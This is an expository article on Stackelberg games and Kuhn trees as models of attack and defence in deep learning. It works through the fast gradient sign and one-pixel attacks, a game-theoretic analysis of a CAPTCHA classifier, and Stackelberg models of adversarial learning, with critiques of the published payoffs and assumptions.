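# Stackelberg games and Kuhn trees for attack and defence in deep learning

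## Leaders, followers and game trees

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first, and another, the follower, sees that move before choosing a response. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this situation in 1934 for firms in a market. A Kuhn tree is a diagram of a game that branches at each move, with marks showing what each player knows when choosing. It is named after the American mathematician Harold W. Kuhn, who published the idea in the early 1950s. Game theorists more often call it the extensive form of a game.

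Machine learning researchers use Stackelberg games and Kuhn trees to describe attack and defence in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The attacker wants a network to make mistakes, while the defender trains the network or decides how to run it, and wants it to withstand attacks. Who moves first, and how much the other player sees of that move, can change both a player's best choice and the result that player gets.

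### Perturbations

The best-known attack alters the network's input. An attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and the network then mislabels it, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. A perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, meant to make a model err. The attack radius, written ε, is the largest change that the rules of the contest allow. It usually limits the change to each pixel separately. For example, if ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel may get lighter or darker by more than 0.03.

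Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed a simple recipe in 2014, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. J is the loss, which training is meant to reduce; it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker uses only the sign of each number, changing each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

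The attack uses the full ε everywhere because, for small changes, the loss is almost linear in the pixel values. A perturbation therefore raises the loss by about the sum of (change × gradient) over all values, and each term is largest when the change has the full permitted size and the same sign as the gradient. The total rise is then about ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute sizes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if the gradient averages only 0.001 in absolute size, a radius of 0.03 raises the loss by about 4.5. Because linearity is only an approximation, stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

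Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, the numbers set by training. A white-box attacker has them, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, treats the two kinds of attack under separate headings. If the answers include probabilities, a black-box attacker can estimate the slope for one pixel value from two queries, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. Estimating a single gradient this way for the picture above takes 301,056 queries. Black-box attackers therefore look for methods that need fewer queries, or build the perturbation against a network of their own and hope that it also works on the target.

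In game terms, a white-box attacker has seen the defender's move, while a black-box attacker has seen only part of it and learns more with every query.

### Stackelberg's model

Von Stackelberg started from Cournot's model of a duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and neither sees the other's choice. Suppose that the price is 12 minus the total output and that production costs nothing. If both firms choose at once, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose that firm 1 fixes its output first and firm 2 sees it. If firm 1 makes q units, firm 2 earns most by making (12 − q)/2. Firm 1 can work this out, and it earns most with q = 6. Firm 2 then makes 3, the price falls to 3, and firm 1 earns 18 while firm 2 earns 9.

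Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives two conditions for this kind of advantage: the leader cannot go back on its commitment, and the follower sees the commitment before moving. A firm gains nothing by merely announcing that it will make 6 units, because its rival knows the firm would earn more by making 4.5 once the rival had settled on 3.

In symbols, let u_L(x, y) and u_F(x, y) be the payoffs of leader and follower when the leader plays x and the follower plays y. The follower's best responses to x are the moves that pay the follower most, given x:

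BR(x) = { y : u_F(x, y) ≥ u_F(x, z) for every other move z }

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (x*, y*), with y* in BR(x*), such that

u_L(x*, y*) = max over x of [ max over y in BR(x) of u_L(x, y) ]

The outer maximum is the leader's choice among moves, each judged by the outcome it will lead to. When several responses are equally good for the follower, the inner maximum selects the one that is best for the leader. Assuming that the follower will choose this response is convenient but not always safe.

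A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The outputs 6 and 3 are not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous duopoly because, with the second firm at 3, the first would gain by changing to 4.5. The firms keep to these outputs in the sequential game only because the first firm cannot change its output after the second has chosen.

The symbol y* stands only for the move the follower ends up making. The follower's strategy is a function f that assigns a response f(x) to every move x the leader might make, including those it never makes. In the duopoly, f is the rule "make (12 − q)/2", and y* = 3 is its value at q = 6. The leader stays at 6 because of how the follower would respond to 5 or 7, so the other values of f matter just as much.

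When the attacker is the follower, its strategy is a function that takes any network and returns a perturbation against it. The fast gradient sign method is one such function, because the gradient it uses depends on the network's weights, so changing the network changes the perturbation. A set of perturbed images made against an earlier network is only one value of such a function. A defender who trains on that set has prepared only for those perturbations, and an attacker who sees the new network will compute different ones.

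### Kuhn's trees

Kuhn (1950), in *Extensive Games*, set out his version of the game tree in seven pages, and a second paper followed in 1953. Von Neumann had given an earlier definition in 1928. A Kuhn tree consists of the following parts:

- a rooted tree, in which play starts at the root and takes one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf;
- an owner for every node that is not a leaf, either one of the players or chance;
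- a probability for every branch that leaves a chance node;
- information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player who must move cannot tell apart;
- a payoff for every player at every leaf.

All nodes in one information set offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart by the moves available. MIT's course notes *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) illustrate the definition with Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a three-card deck. Chance moves first, and its node has six branches, one for each possible deal, each with probability 1/6. A first player who holds the king knows only that the opponent has one of the other two cards. The six nodes at which the first player opens the betting therefore form three information sets of two nodes each.

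A pure strategy in a Kuhn tree assigns one move to each of the player's information sets. If the follower sees the leader's move, each of the follower's nodes is its own information set, so the follower's strategy is a function that can give a different response to each leader move. If the follower does not see the move, all the follower's nodes lie in one information set and the response must be the same at every node.

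A simultaneous game can also be drawn as a tree. One player's node has to come first, but this order doesn't matter as long as the second mover has a single information set. Whether a model of attack and defence is a Stackelberg game therefore depends first on the follower's information sets, and only then on the order of events. An attacker who strikes in March against a network trained in January, without having learned anything about it, is playing a simultaneous game.

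### What commitment is worth

A small game can show what a leader gains. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first. The game is a variant of one that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used in 2006, in which the follower gets 1 instead of 2 at bottom-right.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

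When the two players move simultaneously, the root of the tree belongs to the leader and has two branches, top and bottom. Each branch leads to a follower node, and both nodes are in the same information set. Each follower node has two branches, left and right, and the four leaves carry the payoffs in the table. Top pays the leader more than bottom in either column (2 against 1, 4 against 3), so the leader plays top. The follower can predict this and plays left, which pays 1 instead of 0. Top and left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it pays the leader 2.

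Now suppose that the leader commits to a row and the follower sees it. The tree's shape, moves and payoffs stay the same, but the follower's information set splits in two, one for each of the follower's nodes. Backward induction, which solves a tree from its last moves to its first, now applies. After top, the follower compares 1 with 0 and goes left, so top is worth 2 to the leader. After bottom, the follower compares 0 with 2 and goes right, so bottom is worth 3. The leader therefore commits to bottom. A sensible leader would not choose this row in simultaneous play, and it is the better choice here only because the follower can see it.

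The second tree has another Nash equilibrium, which shows why backward induction is the better guide. The follower now has four strategies, because it can answer each of the leader's two rows with left or right. One strategy is to play left whatever the leader does. Against it, the leader does best with top, which pays 2 rather than the 1 from bottom. After top, the follower has no reason to change, so neither player gains by changing alone. But the follower's strategy includes a threat to answer bottom with left. If the leader did play bottom, the follower would have no reason to carry out the threat, because left would give it 2 less than right.

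Subgame perfection rules such threats out. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node, contains everything after that node and splits no information set. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After bottom, "left" is not a best response, so subgame perfection eliminates the equilibrium with the threat and keeps the one in which the leader gets 3. It eliminates no equilibria in the simultaneous tree, because the follower's two nodes share an information set and the only subgame is the whole game.

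### Commitment to a probability

Players can also randomise. A player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan from a probability distribution before the game starts, while a player using a behaviour strategy makes a separate draw at each information set on reaching it. With one move per player the two are the same, but in longer trees they can differ. Kuhn's theorem states that if a player has perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they did or knew earlier, then every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that leads to each leaf with the same probability whatever the others do, and vice versa. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025), a set of lecture notes, treats this as the central result about strategies in trees. To convert a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy, the probability of a move at an information set is the total probability of the plans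 that allow play to reach that set and choose the move there, divided by the total probability of all plans that allow play to reach it.

Kuhn's theorem fails without perfect recall. Suppose a player moves left or right twice, and has forgotten the first move by the time of the second. A mixed strategy can put probability one half on "left, left" and one half on "right, right", so that the two moves always match. If the player instead draws each move separately, the moves always match only if the player always chooses the same side, which rules out the other matching outcome. The perfect recall condition matters in games of many rounds, such as a long exchange between a chatbot and a user who tries to get past its refusals, if the defender's system keeps no record of earlier turns.

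Back in the two-by-two game, the leader can do better than 3 by committing to a probability. Let p be the probability of top. The follower sees p, but does not see which row comes out. Left then gives the follower p on average and right gives 2(1 − p), so right is at least as good as long as p is no greater than 2/3. With the follower on right, the leader gets

4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

which rises with p. The best commitment is therefore p = 2/3, where the leader gets 11/3, or about 3.67.

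In the tree for this version, the root has infinitely many branches, one for each p between 0 and 1. Each leads to a node where the follower sees p and goes left or right. Chance then picks the row, top with probability p, and the players receive their payoffs. The order matters. If the leader instead tossed a coin between the two pure commitments, chance would move before the follower, who would see the resulting row, and the leader would average between 2 and 3. Conitzer points out that committing to a random mix can do better than the best pure commitment, whereas choosing a commitment at random never does better than choosing the best one.

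*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) mentions security patrols as the main application, including a system at Los Angeles airport. The follower there is an attacker who watches for weeks and learns how often the guards visit each terminal, but still does not know where they are on a given morning.

A tree with infinitely many branches is awkward to compute with. Allowing only probabilities in steps of 1/100 makes it finite, but with ten rows instead of two this still leaves about 4.3 trillion commitments. Conitzer describes a faster method that never builds the tree. For each of the follower's answers, it finds the leader's best mix among those to which that answer is a best response, then keeps the best result overall. In the example, left is a best response when p is at least 2/3, and the leader then gets 1 + p, which is at most 2. Right gives the leader 11/3, so the method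 keeps the mix for right. Finding the best mix for each answer is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large.

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy, and whose follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. *Stackelberg games*, lecture notes from Columbia University, gives a short proof. The leader can commit to their equilibrium strategy. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then a best response, and the follower will choose a different best response only if it is at least as good for the leader.

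A leader who can commit only to a single pure move has no such guarantee. In matching pennies, where the follower wins by showing the same side as the leader, a leader who must show heads or tails first loses every time. A leader who commits to playing each side half the time, and reveals only those odds, breaks even on average. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer concludes from von Neumann's minimax theorem that in two-player zero-sum games the best mixed strategies to commit to are exactly the Nash strategies, so leading brings neither gain nor loss. Attack and defence often come close to zero-sum, as in the min-max objective of adversarial training, where the defender minimises the loss that the attacker maximises. Deploying a single fixed network that the attacker can inspect is a pure commitment, so for a defender in such a game,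 being able to randomise may matter more than the order of moves.

### Ties

The leader gets 11/3 only if the follower breaks a tie in the leader's favour. At p = 2/3 the follower gets 2/3 from either column, so it has no reason to prefer right. If it goes left, the leader gets 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3, which is less than in simultaneous play. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* makes the same tie-breaking assumption for a very similar game and notes in a footnote that the optimum is not well defined without it.

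Game theorists call the solution with kindly ties a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the weak version the leader expects ties to go the wrong way, and the inner maximum in the definition becomes a minimum:

sup over x of [ min over y in BR(x) of u_L(x, y) ]

A cautious leader in the example stays a little below 2/3. At p = 2/3 − d, the follower strictly prefers right by a margin of 3d, and the leader gets 11/3 − d. By shrinking d, the leader can get arbitrarily close to 11/3 but never reach it, because the worst case drops to 5/3 at p = 2/3. This is why the formula uses "sup", the least upper bound, instead of a maximum. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that the kindly and cautious values agree in generic games, which are roughly all games except those whose payoffs satisfy special equalities.

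Bulinski and colleagues accept the result about values but object that it does not make the recommended commitment safe. They call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. For payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, they prove that with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. In the example, the leader's payoff is linear in p as long as the follower strictly prefers right, so it is highest at an end of that range. The leader therefore keeps raising p until either the choice is pure or the follower is just about to switch. The leader's loss if the follower chooses the worse response is usually not trivial. If the leader's payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the two responses differ by at most D in the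 leader's payoff is at most a constant times D/W.

In the two-by-two game the gap is 2, and a slight misjudgement is enough to open it. Suppose the leader believes the follower's payoff at bottom-right is 2, but it is really 1.9. At p = 2/3 the follower then gets 0.63 from right and 0.67 from left, so it goes left and leaves the leader with 5/3. Committing to bottom would have given the leader 3 in either case. Bulinski and colleagues point to methods in which the leader allows for any response within some tolerance of the follower's best and plans for the worst of these. With a tolerance of 0.3, the leader in the example has to keep p just under 0.567 and gets nearly 3.57. Giving up a tenth of a point seems reasonable to avoid ending up with 5/3, since an attacker's payoffs are rarely known to the second decimal.

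Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, worry less about a single follower. They argue in a footnote that an indifferent follower might reasonably choose the action that is better for the leader. That is hard to accept when the follower is an attacker. But both papers note that the choice does not matter in a zero-sum game with one follower, because the leader is then indifferent whenever the follower is. It matters again when the attacker bears a cost that does not benefit the defender, such as the price of queries. The attacker may then be indifferent between a cheap attack that does moderate harm and an expensive one that does great harm, although the second is much worse for the defender.

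The problem is worse with several followers, the case Li and colleagues study. Once the leader has moved, the followers play a game among themselves, which may have more than one Nash equilibrium. A robust leader assumes they will reach the one that is worst for the leader. In one example, the leader chooses 0 or 1 and loses the sum of two followers' gains. If the leader chooses 0, the followers' game has two equilibria, in which the leader loses 4 or 6. If the leader chooses 1, the losses are 2 or 200. An optimistic leader chooses 1 and hopes to lose 2, but the followers have good reason to settle on the other equilibrium, where each gains 100 instead of 1. A robust leader chooses 0 and loses at most 6.

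## A CAPTCHA classifier attacked in two ways

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to let people into a website and keep automated programs out, often a picture of distorted letters and digits. In *A Game Theoretical Vulnerability Analysis of Adversarial Attack*, Hossain, Tavakkoli and Sengupta (2022) used two methods to attack a neural network that reads such pictures, and drew the contest as a Kuhn tree. They used 20,000 images of four characters each. The attacker leads by choosing either the fast gradient sign method or the one-pixel attack. The defender, who runs the network, follows by retraining it or leaving it alone.

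Programs that read CAPTCHAs are more often used by attackers than targeted by them. *A blessing in disguise* (2019) proposes perturbing the puzzles so that automated solvers fail, so the defender is the player who perturbs. Hossain and colleagues reverse these roles. In their game, the network is part of the system being protected, and every misread picture is a loss to the defender. Swapping the roles would leave the numbers in the tree unchanged, but high accuracy would then be a success for the attacker.

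### The one-pixel attack

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by a small amount. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tried the opposite extreme: they changed a single pixel by as much as they liked. Their attacker solves

maximise f_adv(x + e) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1

where x is the picture, e is the perturbation and f_adv is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label the attacker wants. The symbol ‖e‖₀ stands for the number of pixels that e changes, so the attack radius is a count of pixels and puts no limit on the size of the change.

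Su and colleagues searched with differential evolution, which needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradient. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it makes 400 new ones, each by combining three old candidates chosen at random. A new candidate replaces the old one it competes with only if it fools the network better. With a limit of 100 rounds, one search takes at most about 40,000 queries.

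Su and colleagues tested 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the website Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 collection, which includes some blurred, rotated and noisy pictures. Depending on the network, they could get at least one wrong label for between 63.5% and 72.9% of the pictures. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, under what they call a more limited scenario, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, where one pixel is a much smaller part of the picture, the rate was 16%.

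According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), networks that are vulnerable to the usual small, spread-out perturbations may withstand a change to one pixel, and the reverse also happens. The fast gradient sign method, which makes spread-out perturbations, requires the network's weights, while the one-pixel attack requires only its outputs. An attacker who can choose between the two, as in the CAPTCHA game, must therefore have the weights.

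### From accuracies to payoffs

Hossain and colleagues measured how many pictures the network still read correctly under each attack, then retrained it and measured again, in two stages.

| | Attacked, not retrained | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast gradient sign** | 33% | 68.3% | 88.5% |
| **One pixel** | 56% | 71% | 91.1% |

Each accuracy becomes a pair of payoffs that add up to 10. The defender gets the accuracy percentage divided by ten, and the attacker gets the rest. An accuracy of 33% gives the defender 3.3 and the attacker 6.7 (the tree has 6.6, apparently a rounding error), while 88.5% gives the defender 8.85 and the attacker 1.15. The game is equivalent to a zero-sum game because subtracting 5 from every payoff would make each pair add up to zero without changing either player's choices.

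Backward induction starts with the second retraining. After fast gradient sign and one retraining, the defender compares 6.83 with 8.85 and retrains again. After one pixel the comparison is 7.1 with 9.11, and the defender again retrains. These values move back to the first stage and leave four outcomes, with the attacker's payoff first in each cell:

| | Leave | Retrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast gradient sign** | 6.7, 3.3 | 1.15, 8.85 |
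| **One pixel** | 4.4, 5.6 | 0.89, 9.11 |

The defender retrains whichever attack it faces, because retraining raises its payoff from 3.3 to 8.85 against fast gradient sign and from 5.6 to 9.11 against the other attack. The attacker foresees this and chooses fast gradient sign, which gives it 1.15 instead of 0.89. The resulting payoffs, 1.15 for the attacker and 8.85 for the defender, match the equilibrium that Hossain and colleagues report.

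In the paper's payoff table, the cell for one pixel without retraining contains (5.6, 4.4), which looks reversed. Every other cell lists the attacker's payoff first, and at 56% accuracy the paper's rule gives 5.6 to the defender. This does not affect the reported equilibrium, because the defender prefers the 9.11 from retraining to either 4.4 or 5.6, but it would matter if the payoffs included a penalty for retraining.

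Hossain and colleagues' payoffs do not support their conclusion that the defender will benefit from estimating which attack is coming and taking precautions. A defender who retrains after either attack gains nothing from knowing which one it was, and a perfect forecast would leave the outcome at (1.15, 8.85).

### How far to trust the retrained accuracies

The attacker's choice in equilibrium depends on a gap of 2.6 percentage points, between accuracies of 88.5% and 91.1% after retraining. The paper's text describes retraining the network on the test data. Researchers normally keep test pictures out of training, because a network can memorise its training pictures and score well on them without having learned to read new ones. Both accuracies may therefore be too high, possibly by different amounts. If the gap were reversed on new pictures, the attacker would choose one pixel. The decision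 to retrain is less sensitive to this problem, since it holds as long as the retrained network's accuracy is above 33% under fast gradient sign and above 56% under one pixel.

The second stage begins at 68.3% and 71%, where the first stage ended, so the payoffs include no loss from a new attack on the retrained network. A real attacker could compute new perturbations against that network or switch to the other attack, but the tree leaves out both possibilities.

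The table also has no figure for a network retrained against one attack and then hit with the other. That figure isn't needed as long as the defender sees the attack and retrains on pictures of that kind. But a defender who cannot see the attack has to choose which perturbed pictures to train on, so "retrain" becomes at least two moves, and the mismatched pairs of attack and retraining need their own payoffs. Those payoffs could be well below 8.85, given the finding that resistance to one attack need not carry over to the other.

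An equilibrium among two attacks is a modest result, because it means only that the attacker prefers one of them to the other. Hossain and colleagues name several attacks they left out and plan to extend the game beyond two. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* proves a stronger result for a classifier with two labels whose boundary is locally a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. In that model, a fast gradient attack and randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input, form a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof needs this strong assumption about the classifier. The CAPTCHA study uses a real network, but its result does not extend to attacks outside its list.

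### Stackelberg or simultaneous

Hossain and colleagues call their game a simultaneous two-player game and, two sentences later, a Stackelberg game in a Kuhn tree. Hossain's 2022 thesis, *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attack*, includes the same CAPTCHA game and again describes it in both terms. A single tree can't represent both, because the game is Stackelberg only if the defender sees which attack the attacker chose.

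The confusion arises easily because a model of commitment rests on two assumptions that usually occur together: one player moves first, and the other observes that move perfectly. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) separated them. In the CAPTCHA tree one player moves first, but Hossain and colleagues write that the attack is unknown to the classifier, which points to a simultaneous game.

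With these payoffs, the game ends at 1.15 for the attacker and 8.85 for the defender whether the attacker leads, the defender leads, or they move without seeing each other's choice. The fast gradient sign attack gives the attacker a higher payoff than the one-pixel attack whether the defender retrains (1.15 against 0.89) or not (6.7 against 4.4). Retraining gives the defender a higher payoff under either attack. Each player's best move is therefore the same whatever the other does, so neither gains from knowing the other's move or from committing first.

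### Imperfect and incomplete information

Hossain and colleagues call their game one of incomplete information because the defender knows neither the type of attack nor the number of attacks. Game theorists, however, call information incomplete when players do not know the rules of the game, such as each other's payoffs or available strategies, and imperfect when they do not know the earlier moves. Harsanyi (1967) warned against confusing the two in a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) makes the same distinction, between information about the structure of a game and information about its play.

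A defender who does not know whether the pictures contain one altered pixel or thousands has imperfect information, because the attack is an earlier move that the defender did not see. Not knowing the number of attacks could be uncertainty about the rules, if it means the defender does not know how long the game will last. But the tree does not represent any uncertainty about the rules, because both players know that it has two stages and two attacks.

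Harsanyi also showed how to represent such uncertainty in a game tree. Chance moves first and settles whatever the players are unsure of, such as whether an attacker has the network's weights. Each player learns only part of the result, but all of them know the probabilities. The game then has complete but imperfect information, so it can be drawn as an ordinary Kuhn tree. This avoids an endless regress in which each player must guess the other's payoffs, then the other's guess about their own payoffs, and so on. To use this method, the CAPTCHA game's tree would need a chance node at the root that determines which attacks are available to the attacker.

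### Thresholds drawn as moves

The tree also presents two accuracy thresholds, 50% or less in the first stage and 85% or more in the second, as if a player could choose them. Accuracy results from the attacker's perturbation and the defender's training, so in a Kuhn tree it should be reflected in the payoffs. If the players cannot predict how well training will go, accuracy belongs at a chance node, with a probability for each result.

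A threshold can still be part of the defender's strategy. The rule "Retrain if accuracy falls to 50% or below" specifies the defender's response to each attack, as a follower's strategy must. Under this rule, the defender retrains after the fast gradient sign attack, which reduces the network's accuracy to 33%, but does nothing after the one-pixel attack, which reduces it to 56%. Hossain and colleagues report accuracies for retraining after the one-pixel attack, which does not fit this rule.

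A rule that tolerates mild attacks makes sense only if retraining carries a penalty. Without one, an attacker who knew the rule would choose the one-pixel attack and get 4.4 instead of 1.15, while the defender would get 5.6 instead of 8.85. The defender would also have no reason to stick to the rule, since retraining after a one-pixel attack would still bring 9.11.

### Putting a price on retraining

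The following variant does not come from Hossain and colleagues. It uses their accuracies, with the reversed cell corrected, and adds an invented penalty that subtracts 4 points from the defender for retraining. The attacker does not receive these points. The penalty might stand for computing time, staff or downtime for the network.

| | Leave | Retrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast gradient sign** | 6.7, 3.3 | 1.15, 4.85 |
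| **One pixel** | 4.4, 5.6 | 0.89, 5.11 |

Suppose first that the defender sees the attack. After a fast gradient sign attack, retraining still raises the defender's payoff, from 3.3 to 4.85. After a one-pixel attack, retraining would lower it from 5.6 to 5.11, so the defender leaves the network alone. The attacker therefore chooses one pixel, which yields 4.4 rather than the 1.15 from fast gradient sign. The resulting payoffs are 4.4 for the attacker and 5.6 for the defender.

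Now suppose the defender can't see which attack the attacker chose. Fast gradient sign still gives the attacker a higher payoff in both columns, so the attacker uses it. The defender can infer this and retrains, so the payoffs are (1.15, 4.85).

If the defender leads, the outcome is the same as with a hidden attack. The attacker answers either choice with fast gradient sign, which gives the defender a payoff of 4.85 with retraining and 3.3 without, so the defender retrains. Randomising does not help, because the attacker's answer never changes. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* similarly shows that in many patrol games the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. That result can fail when one attacker can strike several targets at once.

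Observation changes the outcome because the attacker can keep the defender from retraining the network by visibly choosing the weaker attack. The attacker would prefer to use the stronger attack, fast gradient sign, on a network that nobody retrains, for a payoff of 6.7, but a defender who sees that attack will retrain. The weaker one-pixel attack does too little damage to justify retraining, so the attacker benefits from choosing it when the defender can see the choice. When the choice is hidden, the attacker gains nothing by holding back, because the defender cannot tell which attack was used. If the defender expected the one-pixel attack and left the network alone, the attacker would switch to fast gradient sign.

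Both players do better when the defender can see the attack. The attacker gets 4.4 instead of 1.15, and the defender gets 5.6 instead of 4.85. This could not happen in the original game, where the payoffs always add up to 10. Here retraining reduces the total by 4, and the defender avoids retraining when it can see the attack. A defender in this position should want attackers to know that the system detects and identifies attacks.

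Before its cost is subtracted, retraining adds 5.55 points to the defender's payoff after a fast gradient sign attack and 3.51 after a one-pixel attack. Observation matters if the cost lies between these two numbers. Below 3.51, the defender retrains after both attacks, as in the published game. Above 5.55, the defender never retrains, and the attacker uses fast gradient sign and gets 6.7. A cost of 4 equals 40 percentage points of accuracy, which seems far too much for retraining a small CAPTCHA reader, so the published equilibrium may well be right for its intended case.

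Within that range, the 50% threshold is the defender's best strategy when the attack is visible. Any threshold from 33% to just under 56% would work equally well, because it separates the attack worth retraining against from the one that isn't. The cost also means that the reversed cell in the published table affects the outcome. With (5.6, 4.4) for one pixel and no retraining, the defender would prefer 5.11 to 4.4 and retrain after both attacks. The attacker would then return to fast gradient sign, and seeing the attack would again make no difference.

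### Attacks seen only in part

A real defender usually sees an attack imperfectly, because detection software may raise a false alarm, miss an attack or mistake one kind for another. Bagwell found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. The same reasoning applies to the game with costly retraining. Suppose that software identifies the attack correctly 95% of the time and names the wrong one otherwise, and that the attacker always uses one pixel. A defender who knows this treats every report of fast gradient sign as an error and leaves the network alone. But then the attacker can safely use fast gradient sign. The only equilibrium without randomising is the same as when the attack is hidden, with payoffs (1.15, 4.85).

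Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's claim depends crucially on leaving out mixed strategies. The same example supports their objection. A defender who is unsure which attack was used gains 1.55 by retraining if it was fast gradient sign and loses 0.49 if it was one pixel. Retraining is therefore better on average when the probability of fast gradient sign exceeds 0.49/(1.55 + 0.49), or about 24%.

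With software that is right 95% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker uses fast gradient sign in about 1.6% of attacks. At that rate, reports of fast gradient sign are true 24% of the time, which is just often enough for the defender to retrain after about 45% of them. The attacker then expects a payoff of about 4.32 from either attack, slightly less than the 4.4 available under perfect observation. The difference shrinks to zero as the software improves.

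So the game has one equilibrium in which noise destroys the attacker's advantage and another in which noise barely matters, and theory does not settle which one people will play. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) describes a laboratory test of four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's example, each with a different signal quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction. However, the subjects played a small game repeatedly, which differs from the situation of an attacker who may strike once and disappear.

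Observing the attack may also have a cost. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games, if the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. In the Stackelberg duopoly, for example, the leading firm would lose its advantage and both firms would return to the Cournot outcome. This happens because a follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay to observe it, and the leader then has no reason to keep to the commitment.

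In the CAPTCHA example, the attacker can keep its advantage even if inspecting lowers the defender's payoff, provided both players randomise. Suppose each inspection lowers that payoff by 0.1 points. If the attacker uses fast gradient sign about 6.5% of the time, the average benefit of inspecting offsets this loss, so the defender is willing to inspect at random. If the defender inspects 41% of attacks and retrains the network only when it finds fast gradient sign, the attacker gets 4.4 points from either attack.

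The same 41% turns up when detection is a matter of luck. Suppose a system log identifies the attack with probability r and otherwise records nothing, so that the defender may be ignorant but never misled. If the defender leaves the network alone unless the log shows fast gradient sign, that attack pays

1.15r + 6.7(1 − r)

and one pixel pays 4.4. One pixel is at least as good once r reaches about 41%. Above that level the outcome with perfect observation is an equilibrium even without randomising, so the defender can miss more than half of all attacks and still deter the stronger one. Bagwell's argument does not apply, because the log is never wrong, and a defender who finds fast gradient sign in it has no excuse to ignore it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* includes a tree built on a similar idea, in which the defender commits first and is unsure whether the attacker can observe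 the commitment.

Harsanyi's chance node can represent a defender who does not know what the attacker can do. Chance gives the attacker the network's weights with probability w. An attacker with the weights can use either attack, while one without them can use only the one-pixel attack. If the attack is hidden and retraining loses the defender 4 points, an attacker with the weights uses fast gradient sign, so w is also the probability of that attack. The defender retrains if w is above 24% and leaves the network alone if w is below it. In this version, an estimate of the attacker does help the defender, as Hossain and colleagues advised. A defender who sees the attack does not need the estimate, because the best response to each attack is the same whether or not the attacker had a choice.

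## An adversary that shifts the data and a network that retrains

Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and defenders update the filters in response. Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, modelled this as a Stackelberg game in which the spammer leads and the filter follows. They noted that even linear Stackelberg games are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. In a 2010 version with repeated rounds, the defender rebuilds the filter after each attack until the spammer's payoff stops rising or the game reaches its last round.

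Liu later applied the scheme to convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and are often used to recognise images, first in *Adversarial learning games with deep learning models* (2017). *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries* (Chivukula and Liu, 2019) extended it to several attackers, and *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021) changed both the payoffs and the adversary's method of search. Unlike the attacker in the CAPTCHA tree, which picks one of two existing attacks, the adversary here constructs its own change to a whole class of pictures. The network then retrains on the changed pictures, which keep their correct labels.

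### The two payoffs

Each game concerns two labels, such as the handwritten digits 2 and 8. The adversary wants the network to miss pictures with one of them, called the positive class. In the 2019 model, its move α is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values, the same for every picture, and its payoff is

J_L(α, w) = 1 + λ · error(w) − ‖α‖₂

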